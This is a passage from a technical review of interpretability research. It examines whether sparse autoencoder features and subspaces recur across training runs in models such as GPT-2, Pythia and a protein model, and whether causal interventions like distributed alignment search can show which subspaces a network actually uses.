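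Splitting persisted with 128, 256 and 512 groups, including at 128, the true number of features. With eight active groups instead of four, every feature was split. Groups also merged features, and up to three straight features shared a three-dimensional group. Jerpelea and Ananthram then tried a mixture of one-, two- and three-dimensional groups. They calculated that the correct assignment would have a lower loss, but training never reached it because features stayed in whichever group first learned them.

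A different selection rule raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%. When two groups overlap strongly enough, the rule keeps only the one with the longer coefficient vector for that input, and eventually it favours one of them permanently. The remaining failures matter because these data fit the BSF's assumptions almost perfectly, and real activations may not.

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SASA with several seeds, but they report only how much the scores varied. Different subspaces can give similar scores, so the variation doesn't show whether the runs learned the same subspaces.

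*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides some evidence from a real network about groups formed after training. It examines SAEs trained on a model that predicts protein structures. For each concept, the researchers selected up to eight atoms whose activity best matched a chosen atom from the first run, and repeated the selection in two other runs. They averaged the squared cosines of the principal angles between the groups' spans. This average is 1 for identical subspaces and about 0.02 for random eight-dimensional ones. The overlap was low for protein motifs, but the researchers didn't vary the group size or the correlation threshold, and they note that another grouping might reveal a shared subspace.

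## Do the same features and subspaces return when training is repeated?

Most researchers who retrain SAEs compare single atoms rather than groups of atoms. They train an SAE several times on the same network's activations, using a different random seed each time, and count how many atoms recur. Published figures range from 30% to more than 80%, partly because researchers measure agreement differently.

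### How to compare two runs

The order of atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so we have to match the atoms of two runs before comparing them.

One-to-one matching pairs each atom in one run with a different atom in the other, and chooses the pairs that make the average cosine as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds them efficiently. For two dictionaries of n unit-length atoms aᵢ and bⱼ, the score is

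(1/n) · max over pairings π of Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

Best-match cosine drops the one-to-one rule and matches each atom to its closest counterpart in the other run, even if another atom has the same match. If one run has two near-copies of an atom and the other has only one, both copies count as matched, whereas one-to-one matching leaves one of them with a poor match. The choice rarely matters in practice. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two rules produced almost the same set of matched atoms, with an overlap of 0.978.

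Researchers then report either the mean cosine or the share of atoms above a threshold, usually 0.7. These two measures can give very different impressions. A mean of 0.8 could come from every atom turning by 37 degrees, or from 80% of atoms returning exactly while the rest have perpendicular partners. A threshold of 0.7 also counts some mixtures as matches. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine of 0.707 with each, so it would match either.

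Neither measure shows whether two *groups* of atoms span the same subspace. For that we need principal angles. Let U and V be d × r matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the two subspaces. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles, so the mean squared cosine is

(1/r) · tr(PQ), with P = UUᵀ and Q = VVᵀ

P and Q project onto the two subspaces and don't depend on the choice of axes. To find the chance level, we keep the first subspace fixed and draw the second at random, with no preferred direction. The average of Q must then stay the same under every rotation, so it is a multiple of the identity matrix, cI. The trace of Q is always r and the trace of I is d, so c = r/d. The average of tr(PQ) is therefore (r/d) · tr(P) = r²/d, and dividing by r gives a mean squared cosine of

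r/d

The expected overlap between two random planes in GPT-2's 768 dimensions is 0.003. For two random 460-dimensional subspaces it is 0.60, and any two subspaces of that size must share at least 2 · 460 − 768 = 152 dimensions. A high overlap is therefore impressive only if the subspaces are small compared with the whole space.

Even r/d, the overlap expected between random subspaces, is often too low a baseline. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and atoms tend to align with the high-variance directions, so unrelated groups of atoms can overlap more than that.

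### A pessimistic result

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. An atom counted as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same atom in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms. SAEs with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

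The cosines fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated partners. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35% of a run's atoms still had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. If every atom had the same independent 58% chance of being missing from each run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so some atoms are far more repeatable than others.

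Some atoms without counterparts are still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The atom it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and a completely different description. A single run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds, although atoms that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a universal list of the features a model uses.

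### A more optimistic result

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs can learn highly consistent features across training runs, and that researchers should routinely report this consistency. They trained seven SAE designs with 16,384 atoms on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, using 500 million tokens and three seeds, then matched features one-to-one between seeds and measured their mean cosine similarity. TopK reached 0.82, while the standard design, with ReLU and an ℓ1 penalty, reached 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 atoms and two seeds, TopK reached 0.79 and the standard design 0.57. These are best cases, because Song and colleagues chose each design's settings to maximise this score.

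Common atoms were more repeatable than rare ones. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the mean cosine was 0.51 for atoms that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those that fired more than 26,700 times. Matched atoms with a higher cosine also had more similar descriptions. On a scale from 1 to 10, a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions at 8.3 on average for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

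Song and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with a known dictionary. With 160 atoms for 80 true features, the mean cosine with the true features was 0.95, but the mean cosine between runs was only 0.77. Each run recovered the true features, but the spare atoms differed between runs. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't always mean that they failed to recover the true features.

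With 80 atoms for 800 features in 20 dimensions, the two figures were 0.74 and 0.62. Chance could account for much of the 0.74, because the closest of 800 random directions in 20 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.67 with any given direction. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of about 0.14, so chance affects the Pythia results much less.

### Tying the atoms to the data

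Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to prevent instability by restricting where atoms can lie. Their relaxed archetypal SAE (RA-SAE) computes the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

The atoms are the rows of D. The 32,000 rows of C are averages of similar activations, found by k-means clustering before training. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that sum to one, and Λ is a small correction, so every atom stays close to a weighted average of real activations.

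RA-SAE and TopK dictionaries of 2,000 atoms were trained on activations from DINOv2, an image model, with four seeds. Atoms matched across seeds had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 for the RA-SAE and 0.54 for TopK. The RA-SAE explained almost as much of the activations' variance as TopK did (89.3% against 89.5%).

This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The published code starts W as an identity matrix and Λ at zero, so runs that use the same cluster averages begin with the same dictionary, and only their encoders can start differently. The RA-SAE's atoms are also crowded together. Its dictionary has a stable rank of 5.9, so a single direction accounts for 1/5.9, or 17%, of the atoms' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Unrelated atoms in the crowded dictionary will tend to have higher cosines, so the two scores have different chance levels.

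A separate test suggests that the method still has real advantages. Fel and colleagues made collages from known objects and measured how accurately a single atom could detect each one. On DINOv2, the RA-SAE was right 94% of the time and TopK 81%. Clustering by itself reached 77%, so the cluster averages alone don't explain the improvement. However, the method may not transfer easily to language. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that attempts to use it on text activations did not produce competitive reconstructions.

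### Why the verdicts differ

The studies use different networks, dictionary sizes and measures, and they even disagree about which design is more stable:

| Study | Activations | Atoms | Measure | TopK | ReLU with ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward output | 32,768 | Atoms shared by two runs | 42% | Higher than TopK in a test on GPT-2 |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | Mean matched cosine | 0.82 | 0.47 |
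| Fel and colleagues | DINOv2 | 2,000 | Mean matched cosine | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Atoms that return in at least 95% of runs | 52% | 81% |

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the gap between the first two studies. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, so most atoms had a fairly close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose used twice as many atoms and required the encoders to match too. They also found that overlap falls as the number of atoms or the number of active atoms rises. Song and colleagues used 20 active atoms on Pythia, the smallest number they tried. Training time can't explain the gap, because longer training increased the overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens.

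The reversed ranking of TopK and ReLU may come from dead atoms, which almost never fire. Training barely pushes them towards any particular direction, so they have poor matches in other runs. Song and colleagues found many dead atoms in their standard SAEs. Fel and colleagues found none in theirs, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used an additional loss that trains inactive atoms. In both these studies, ReLU was more stable than TopK. The search over settings may also have put ReLU at a disadvantage, because its best score on Pythia came at the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried. Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time.

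Although ReLU is stable, it explained less of the variance than TopK in the GPT-2 comparison (83% with about 62 active atoms, compared with 89% with 64).

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Comparing two runs shows only whether an atom returned once. To estimate how often each atom returns, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each on one billion tokens. For every atom in one run, the paper counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. It calls an atom stable if it returned in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5% (four runs or fewer).

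About 52% of the atoms were stable and 10% unstable, and an average atom returned in about 75% of the runs. (Another table in the same paper gives 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

Unstable atoms fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of positions compared with 0.44%. Of the 64 atoms active at a typical position, about 38 are stable and three are unstable. Unstable atoms also tend to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often respond to grammatical roles and phrases such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable atoms and 11% of those of stable atoms. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions.

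To test how much the unstable atoms matter, the researchers then set to zero either a random selection of stable atoms or four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for the unstable atoms' lower activity. Removing the unstable atoms barely affected the reconstruction, and it damaged GPT-2's next-token predictions much less than removing the stable ones. The comparison is fair to the unstable atoms or even favors them, since four of them together fire on 0.72% of positions. But it measures average effects over all text, so an atom for words that begin with "Tro" could matter a great deal for those words without changing the average much.

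As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. The share also varied widely between settings. With 16,384 atoms, it was 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2, 3% in layer 10 of the same model, and 0.5% in layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. With 65,536 atoms in layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it was 47%.

Researchers pooled the atoms of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 atoms that recurred most often across runs. After brief training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. Some of its atoms became less repeatable during this training, which suggests that less stable directions also help with reconstruction.

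### A network with random weights

The same study repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable atoms fell sharply, leaving most atoms unstable across a wide range of cosine thresholds. The automatic descriptions could still score highly.

Most of the atoms' stability must depend on how training changed GPT-2's weights. If the SAE's design or the statistics of the text were enough to produce the stable atoms, these atoms should also have appeared in the random network used as a control.

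All 96 runs, however, used the same activations in the same order, so only the SAEs' starting weights varied. Paulo and Belrose also kept the data order fixed. Both sets of results therefore measure sensitivity to initialisation, and agreement might be lower if the data changed too. Fel and colleagues found similar instability when they changed 5 or 10% of the dataset, and the atoms Peng and colleagues found also varied with the text collection.

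A shared starting point can also make agreement look better than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that every SAE in it started from the same random seed. Matches between these SAEs may partly reflect the shared seed.

### Do unstable atoms share a subspace?

An unstable atom could be noise or one of many possible axes in a subspace that every run finds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* favours the second explanation, based on three pieces of evidence from GPT-2.

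The first is that unstable atoms occupy fewer dimensions than stable ones. The researchers measured this with the effective rank,

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the ith singular value of the matrix of atoms, divided by the sum of all its singular values. If m singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is m. For equally large samples of atoms, it was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full dimension for unstable atoms and about 0.81 for stable ones. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, that is 450 to 500 dimensions compared with about 620.

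The second is that the leading singular directions of one run's unstable atoms explain the unstable atoms of another run almost as well as they explain their own. This is weaker evidence for a shared subspace than it may seem, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would explain 60% of the variance of any set of atoms on average. The researchers show a random baseline for their synthetic data, but for GPT-2's real activations they compare only the results within a run and between runs.

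A result well above r/d could also arise if each run filled its spare capacity with random directions, drawn independently from a distribution that favours some parts of activation space. With about 1,600 unstable atoms per run, the leading directions of these atoms would be nearly the same in every run, although the atoms had nothing else in common. To test this explanation, one could check whether the leading directions of the *stable* atoms, or of a random selection of atoms, explain another run's unstable atoms equally well.

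The third piece of evidence is stronger. The researchers trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable atoms from their directions in one run, then applied it to another run. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unstable atoms it finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was about 0.7 on both runs. Labelling every atom unstable would score below 0.2. Unstable atoms therefore lie in a recognisable part of activation space that is similar across runs. But a linear classifier needs only one direction along which stable and unstable atoms differ, so its success doesn't establish that the unstable atoms share a subspace.

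A synthetic experiment shows how a shared subspace could cause instability. It used 100 true directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 in a common plane. Each data point was the sum of eight of these directions. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the generic directions almost perfectly. Atoms for the other 20 returned only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned overlapped more than random ones.

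The SAEs' freedom to choose different axes within the plane can't fully explain this result. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, an atom matches any direction within 45.6 degrees of it, about a quarter of all directions in the plane. If a run had placed 20 atoms in the plane at random angles, at least one would have matched any given direction 99.7% of the time. The low return rate suggests that many of the learned atoms point partly out of the plane. The researchers say their results don't prove that this mechanism produces every unstable atom in real models.

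A region of some 450 dimensions that contains 1,600 atoms is also much larger than a plane that represents one feature. Even if the region returns when training is repeated, that doesn't show which atoms belong together or how many features they represent. Researchers have to compare small groups of atoms to find that out.

### Small groups in a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* makes this comparison for a protein model, using groups of up to eight atoms that fire together. Of its five test atoms, four fire where a protein binds zinc, and one fires on a particular histidine, an amino acid, in the active site of certain enzymes. Independent annotations and sequence data confirmed that all five respond to these sites. The four zinc-site atoms were 6 to 13 times as likely to fire at annotated zinc sites as expected from the frequency of the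 relevant amino acids.

None of the five had a close counterpart in the other two runs, with mean cosines between 0.21 and 0.41. If the runs had merely chosen different axes for the same subspaces, the groups should have overlapped strongly. Their mean squared cosines were low:

| Groups compared | Mean squared cosine |
|---|---|
| Artificial plane with rotated axes | 1.00 |
| Groups for single amino acids, matched by direction | 0.85 |
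| Groups for single amino acids, matched by activity | 0.36 |
| Atoms that failed the interpretability test | 0.23 (median 0.15) |
| Five functional sites, matched by activity | 0.13 |
| Random eight-dimensional subspaces | 0.02 |

The functional sites score six times the chance level, but atoms without a recognisable meaning score at least as high. Groups of real atoms evidently overlap much more than random subspaces do, so a score above chance is weak evidence that a subspace has returned. The method can also miss much of a subspace that does return, since matching by activity lowers the score of the control for single amino acids from 0.85 to 0.36.

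The result is evidence against a shared subspace for these five atoms, but the sample is small. These SAEs are also an especially difficult case because they use 256 active atoms in a 384-dimensional space. Unique sparse codes require at least twice as many dimensions as active atoms, which would be 512 here.

The functional sites show that an unstable atom can still be meaningful. When the researchers kept only atoms with a mean matched cosine of at least 0.5, they retained nine of the 17 that had passed their interpretability test but lost all four zinc atoms and the histidine atom. Simpler detectors were more often stable. For each of 18 amino acids with several detectors, the one that covered most occurrences of the amino acid was stable, but only 29 of the 78 others were.

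### Errors that repeat

PCA returns the same wrong axes every time on the parallelogram, and a strong built-in preference can likewise make an SAE repeat the same error on every run. In the GPT-2 comparison, the ReLU SAE with an ℓ1 penalty was the most repeatable design, with 0.3% of its atoms unstable. But Dorrell's result implies that every run of such an SAE may merge a child concept with its parent in the same way.

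Song and colleagues recommend using agreement between runs as a substitute for comparison with the true features, because agreement and recovery of the true features rose together in their synthetic data. But they chose the active features at random and included no parent and child concepts, so their SAEs could not make this error. They do warn that if an SAE has too few active atoms, its runs may agree on the same incomplete set of features, which can be detected by poor reconstruction.

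A stable atom can also be correct yet reveal little about what the network has learned. The detectors that covered most occurrences of an amino acid returned in every Boltz-1 run, but SAEs find hundreds of amino-acid detectors even in a protein language model whose weights were shuffled. Such an atom may only reflect the input amino acid.

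## Can interventions show which subspace the model uses?

A subspace can appear in every training run even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses a subspace, researchers change the activation inside it and check whether the output changes as predicted. Independence and sparsity describe only the activations, but the result of an intervention also depends on how later layers process them.

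### Patching a subspace

Huang and Hahn tested their subspaces by patching in values from another input. Call the input that the network is running on the base, and the other one the source. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the patched activation is

x_patched = x_base + VVᵀ(x_source − x_base)

VVᵀ doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so patching a whole subspace can't determine them.

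Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use patching to search for a subspace, not just to test one. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), works as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions for the variable. Start with any rotation of the layer's activations and assign the first few rotated coordinates to the variable.
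3. Draw a base and a source input. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if the variable had its value from the source.
4. Patch the assigned coordinates, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's, while keeping the network's weights fixed.
5. Report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of patches for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

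Geiger and colleagues use a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, to show why a rotation is needed. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the base (0, 1) the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94, and for the source (1, 1) they have 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron stored the first input, replacing its base value with its source value should change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, patch the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum becomes 1.88 and the output is "true".

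They then trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm for this task computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for these two answers with an accuracy of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60. DAS stayed near chance (0.50) for an algorithm that stores only the first object.

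A subspace can have perfect accuracy without representing what it seems to encode. In a BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace with an accuracy of 1.00 that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But they could split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so it stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

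DAS also requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns this number along with the rotation. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating different attributes in a language model, introduces another version that looks for subspaces meeting several causal criteria at once, which should leave fewer candidates.

Because DAS learns a rotation, it uses the same directions to read a variable and to change it. The directions for reading and changing a variable generally differ, and in the parallelogram example they were 63 degrees apart. Replacing the rotation with an arbitrary invertible matrix allows them to differ but gives the search more freedom.

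### A patch that creates its own pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a successful patch doesn't prove that the network normally uses the patched direction.

Two dimensions are enough to see why. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 or −1, depending on the input, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Now patch along v = (1, 1)/√2, with base (−1, 0) and source (1, 0):

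(−1, 0) + vvᵀ(2, 0) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, the source's value. If we exchange base and source, it becomes −1. Later layers therefore respond as if they were getting information from this plane about which input was present, although they normally get none from it. Patching either coordinate alone has no effect on the output, and neither does patching the whole plane, which gives (1, 0). So patching a one-dimensional subspace can change the output even when patching a larger subspace that contains it does not.

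Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, in the name task that Huang and Hahn also used, where the model should answer "Mary" and not the repeated "John". They used DAS to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched in two places:

- **The hidden neurons of the feedforward block in layer 8.** Earlier research had found that this block contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 hidden neurons but an output of only 768 dimensions, so its output matrix ignores at least 2,304 dimensions.
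- **The residual stream after layer 8.** This is the running sum of the blocks' outputs, which all later layers read.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feedforward block, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
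| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(The preference is the log-odds between the two names, and a reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average. No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so "ignored" there means unread by three attention heads that copy the correct name.)

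In the feedforward block, most of the effect depends on a component that can't affect the output by itself, whereas removing the corresponding component in the residual stream makes little difference. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't require the block to have learned anything about names.

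They consider another explanation, in which the block contains two subspaces for the name order whose effects normally cancel. Patching along one would then stop them from cancelling. They think this is unlikely to be the general explanation, because their argument predicts such directions in almost every feedforward block between two components that exchange information. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

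### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They agree that such directions will be common, but consider them ordinary features of the geometry of representations.

Wu and colleagues base their main argument on a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat h₃ as the faithful direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as the illusory one. Patching along either direction makes the network produce the output for the source input. Wu and colleagues remove the part of the h₃ direction that doesn't affect the output, which leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and find that patching with this vector has only 20% of the original effect. The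 test would therefore reject the faithful direction too.

The 20% arises because they don't rescale the remaining vector to length one. Rescaling restores the effect completely, although they expect it to weaken the effect further. With x = 1 in the base and 5 in the source, the rescaled patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. But the test still doesn't distinguish the faithful direction from the illusory one in this network. The illusory direction leaves a multiple of the same vector, so it also passes after rescaling. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does.

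Both groups accept that the toy network has more than one valid description. Makelov and colleagues point out that a rotation of the hidden layer lets the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. In GPT-2, a similar change of coordinates would have to mix the feedforward block with the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues argue against such mixing because the components of a transformer seem to do different jobs. Their claim about GPT-2 depends on treating its components as meaningful units.

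The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 numbers differently. Wu and colleagues regard 4.2% switched predictions as a failure to find anything. They note that the preference measure can fall by 50% when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's average odds were about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. From there, a 46.7% fall in the measure would bring the odds to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change for a single direction.

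Makelov and colleagues report a similar effect for facts. Patching one direction in GPT2-XL can change its output for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and would probably not work for others. Their own experiments on the name task agree with the original ones, with DAS reaching an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feedforward block.

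### Activations that never occur naturally

In the two-dimensional example, the patch produces (0, 1), an activation that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that this is common. They tested three kinds of intervention: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than natural samples differed from each other.

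They also prove that swapping single coordinates between activations must eventually produce a point outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. On the ideal weekday ring, for example, if Monday is at (1, 0), Wednesday is at (−0.22, 0.97). Patching Monday's first coordinate into Wednesday gives (1, 0.97), which is 1.4 ring radii from the centre and closest in angle to Tuesday, while patching the whole plane gives Monday.

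If patched activations differ from natural ones only in directions that later layers ignore, the difference doesn't affect conclusions about the output, though it may matter for other claims. But an unnatural activation can also switch on units that are normally inactive. In a small network constructed by Grant and colleagues, adding the average difference between classes A and B to a class-B activation makes the network output A. In one of two cases, it does so only through a unit that is inactive for every natural input. In a version with additional context, the same patch produces A in some contexts and a third class in others, so testing only a few contexts could miss the problem.

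As a partial remedy, they add a term to the DAS objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same variable values. In a language model with seven billion parameters, a small weight on this term made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task, they trained one version on this kind of term alone and another on the network's outputs alone. Both were more than 99% accurate, but the first worked better on classes it had not been trained on. They caution that more natural activations don't rule out hidden pathways.

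### If the map can be nonlinear

DAS assumes that a linear map can isolate the variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that

- there are at most countably many inputs, as with text;
- different inputs give different activations in every layer;
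- some activation in every layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

Under the first two assumptions, each activation identifies its input, so a sufficiently complicated map can rearrange the activations to match the algorithm. The third ensures that the map can send each patched combination to an activation that gives the required output. Nonlinear ICA has a similar problem, because a flexible enough map can always find independent coordinates.

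Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such maps can be learned. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found. Invertible neural networks were almost perfect in all three layers, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the type of map. With the most complex maps, accuracy exceeded 80% even on small networks with random weights.

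The results for language models were more extreme. On a version of the name task, nonlinear maps scored 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models can't solve the task even after training. The trained map must therefore have supplied much of the computation that someone reading the score would attribute to the model.

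These maps worked on new sentences but failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Testing on unfamiliar names therefore exposes the problem in this case, although the theorem doesn't cover unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the feature is linear. Otherwise, they say researchers have to weigh accuracy against the map's complexity, but they know of no principled way to do so.

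Restricting the map to be linear helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. In the language models, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own ability during training more closely, but sometimes exceeded it. Geiger and colleagues had also run linear DAS on random networks with 16-dimensional inputs. Its accuracy stayed at chance for small hidden layers but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

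### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations can pass the same test even without learned maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it is small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers tried every way of assigning the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms to groups of neurons. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. So the test did not determine which algorithm the network used or where the network implemented it.

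Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They tested these interpretations less strictly, checking only that each circuit reproduced the output and that its neurons' values fitted the proposed logic gates, so the 159 assignments are the only direct evidence about interventions.

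The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment. But XOR is an unusually easy test to pass, since two binary inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, which suggests that richer behaviour rules out some of the alternatives. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers, though they didn't test these with interventions.

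Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of evidence and using stricter causal criteria, which would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving any component out. Researchers could also accept several explanations if they only want to predict or control behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues interpret the reply by Wu and colleagues partly in this way. But accepting several explanations doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which subspace the network uses.

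### Combining interventions with independence and sparsity

Interventions can reject subspaces that statistical methods would accept. In the two-dimensional example, the first coordinate accounts for all the variation, so PCA would return it on every run. Patching it has no effect, which shows that later layers don't use it.

Requiring independence can in turn rule out directions that patching accepts. In the same example, the coordinate along v determines the coordinate perpendicular to it, so the two are dependent and ISA would not separate them. If two groups of coordinates are exactly independent, exchanging one group between randomly chosen inputs produces activations with the natural distribution, so the patch can't activate a pathway that natural inputs never reach. If the groups are only nearly independent, the patched activations match the natural distribution only approximately,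 and a rare combination of coordinates could still have a large effect.

Testing a sparse code by intervention requires a more specific prediction than "the output will change". In the four-atom dictionary of Nelson and colleagues, the point (1, 1) has two exact codes. Removing an atom from the first code can leave (0, 1), and removing one from the second can leave (0.33, 0.67). Both changes could affect the output, so an effect alone doesn't show which code matches the network's features. If the codes imply different outputs after the removal, the experiment can help choose between them.

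Even a successful intervention may not identify the direction precisely. In GPT-2's residual stream, Makelov and colleagues compared the direction found by DAS with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. They consider both faithful to the model's computation, but the cosine between them is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. Patching along the DAS direction switched 75% of predictions, while patching along the other switched 45%. Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation with three random seeds but report only the best accuracy, so their results don't show whether the three runs found the same subspace. Researchers could check this by removing the directions that later layers ignore and then measuring the principal angles between the subspaces.
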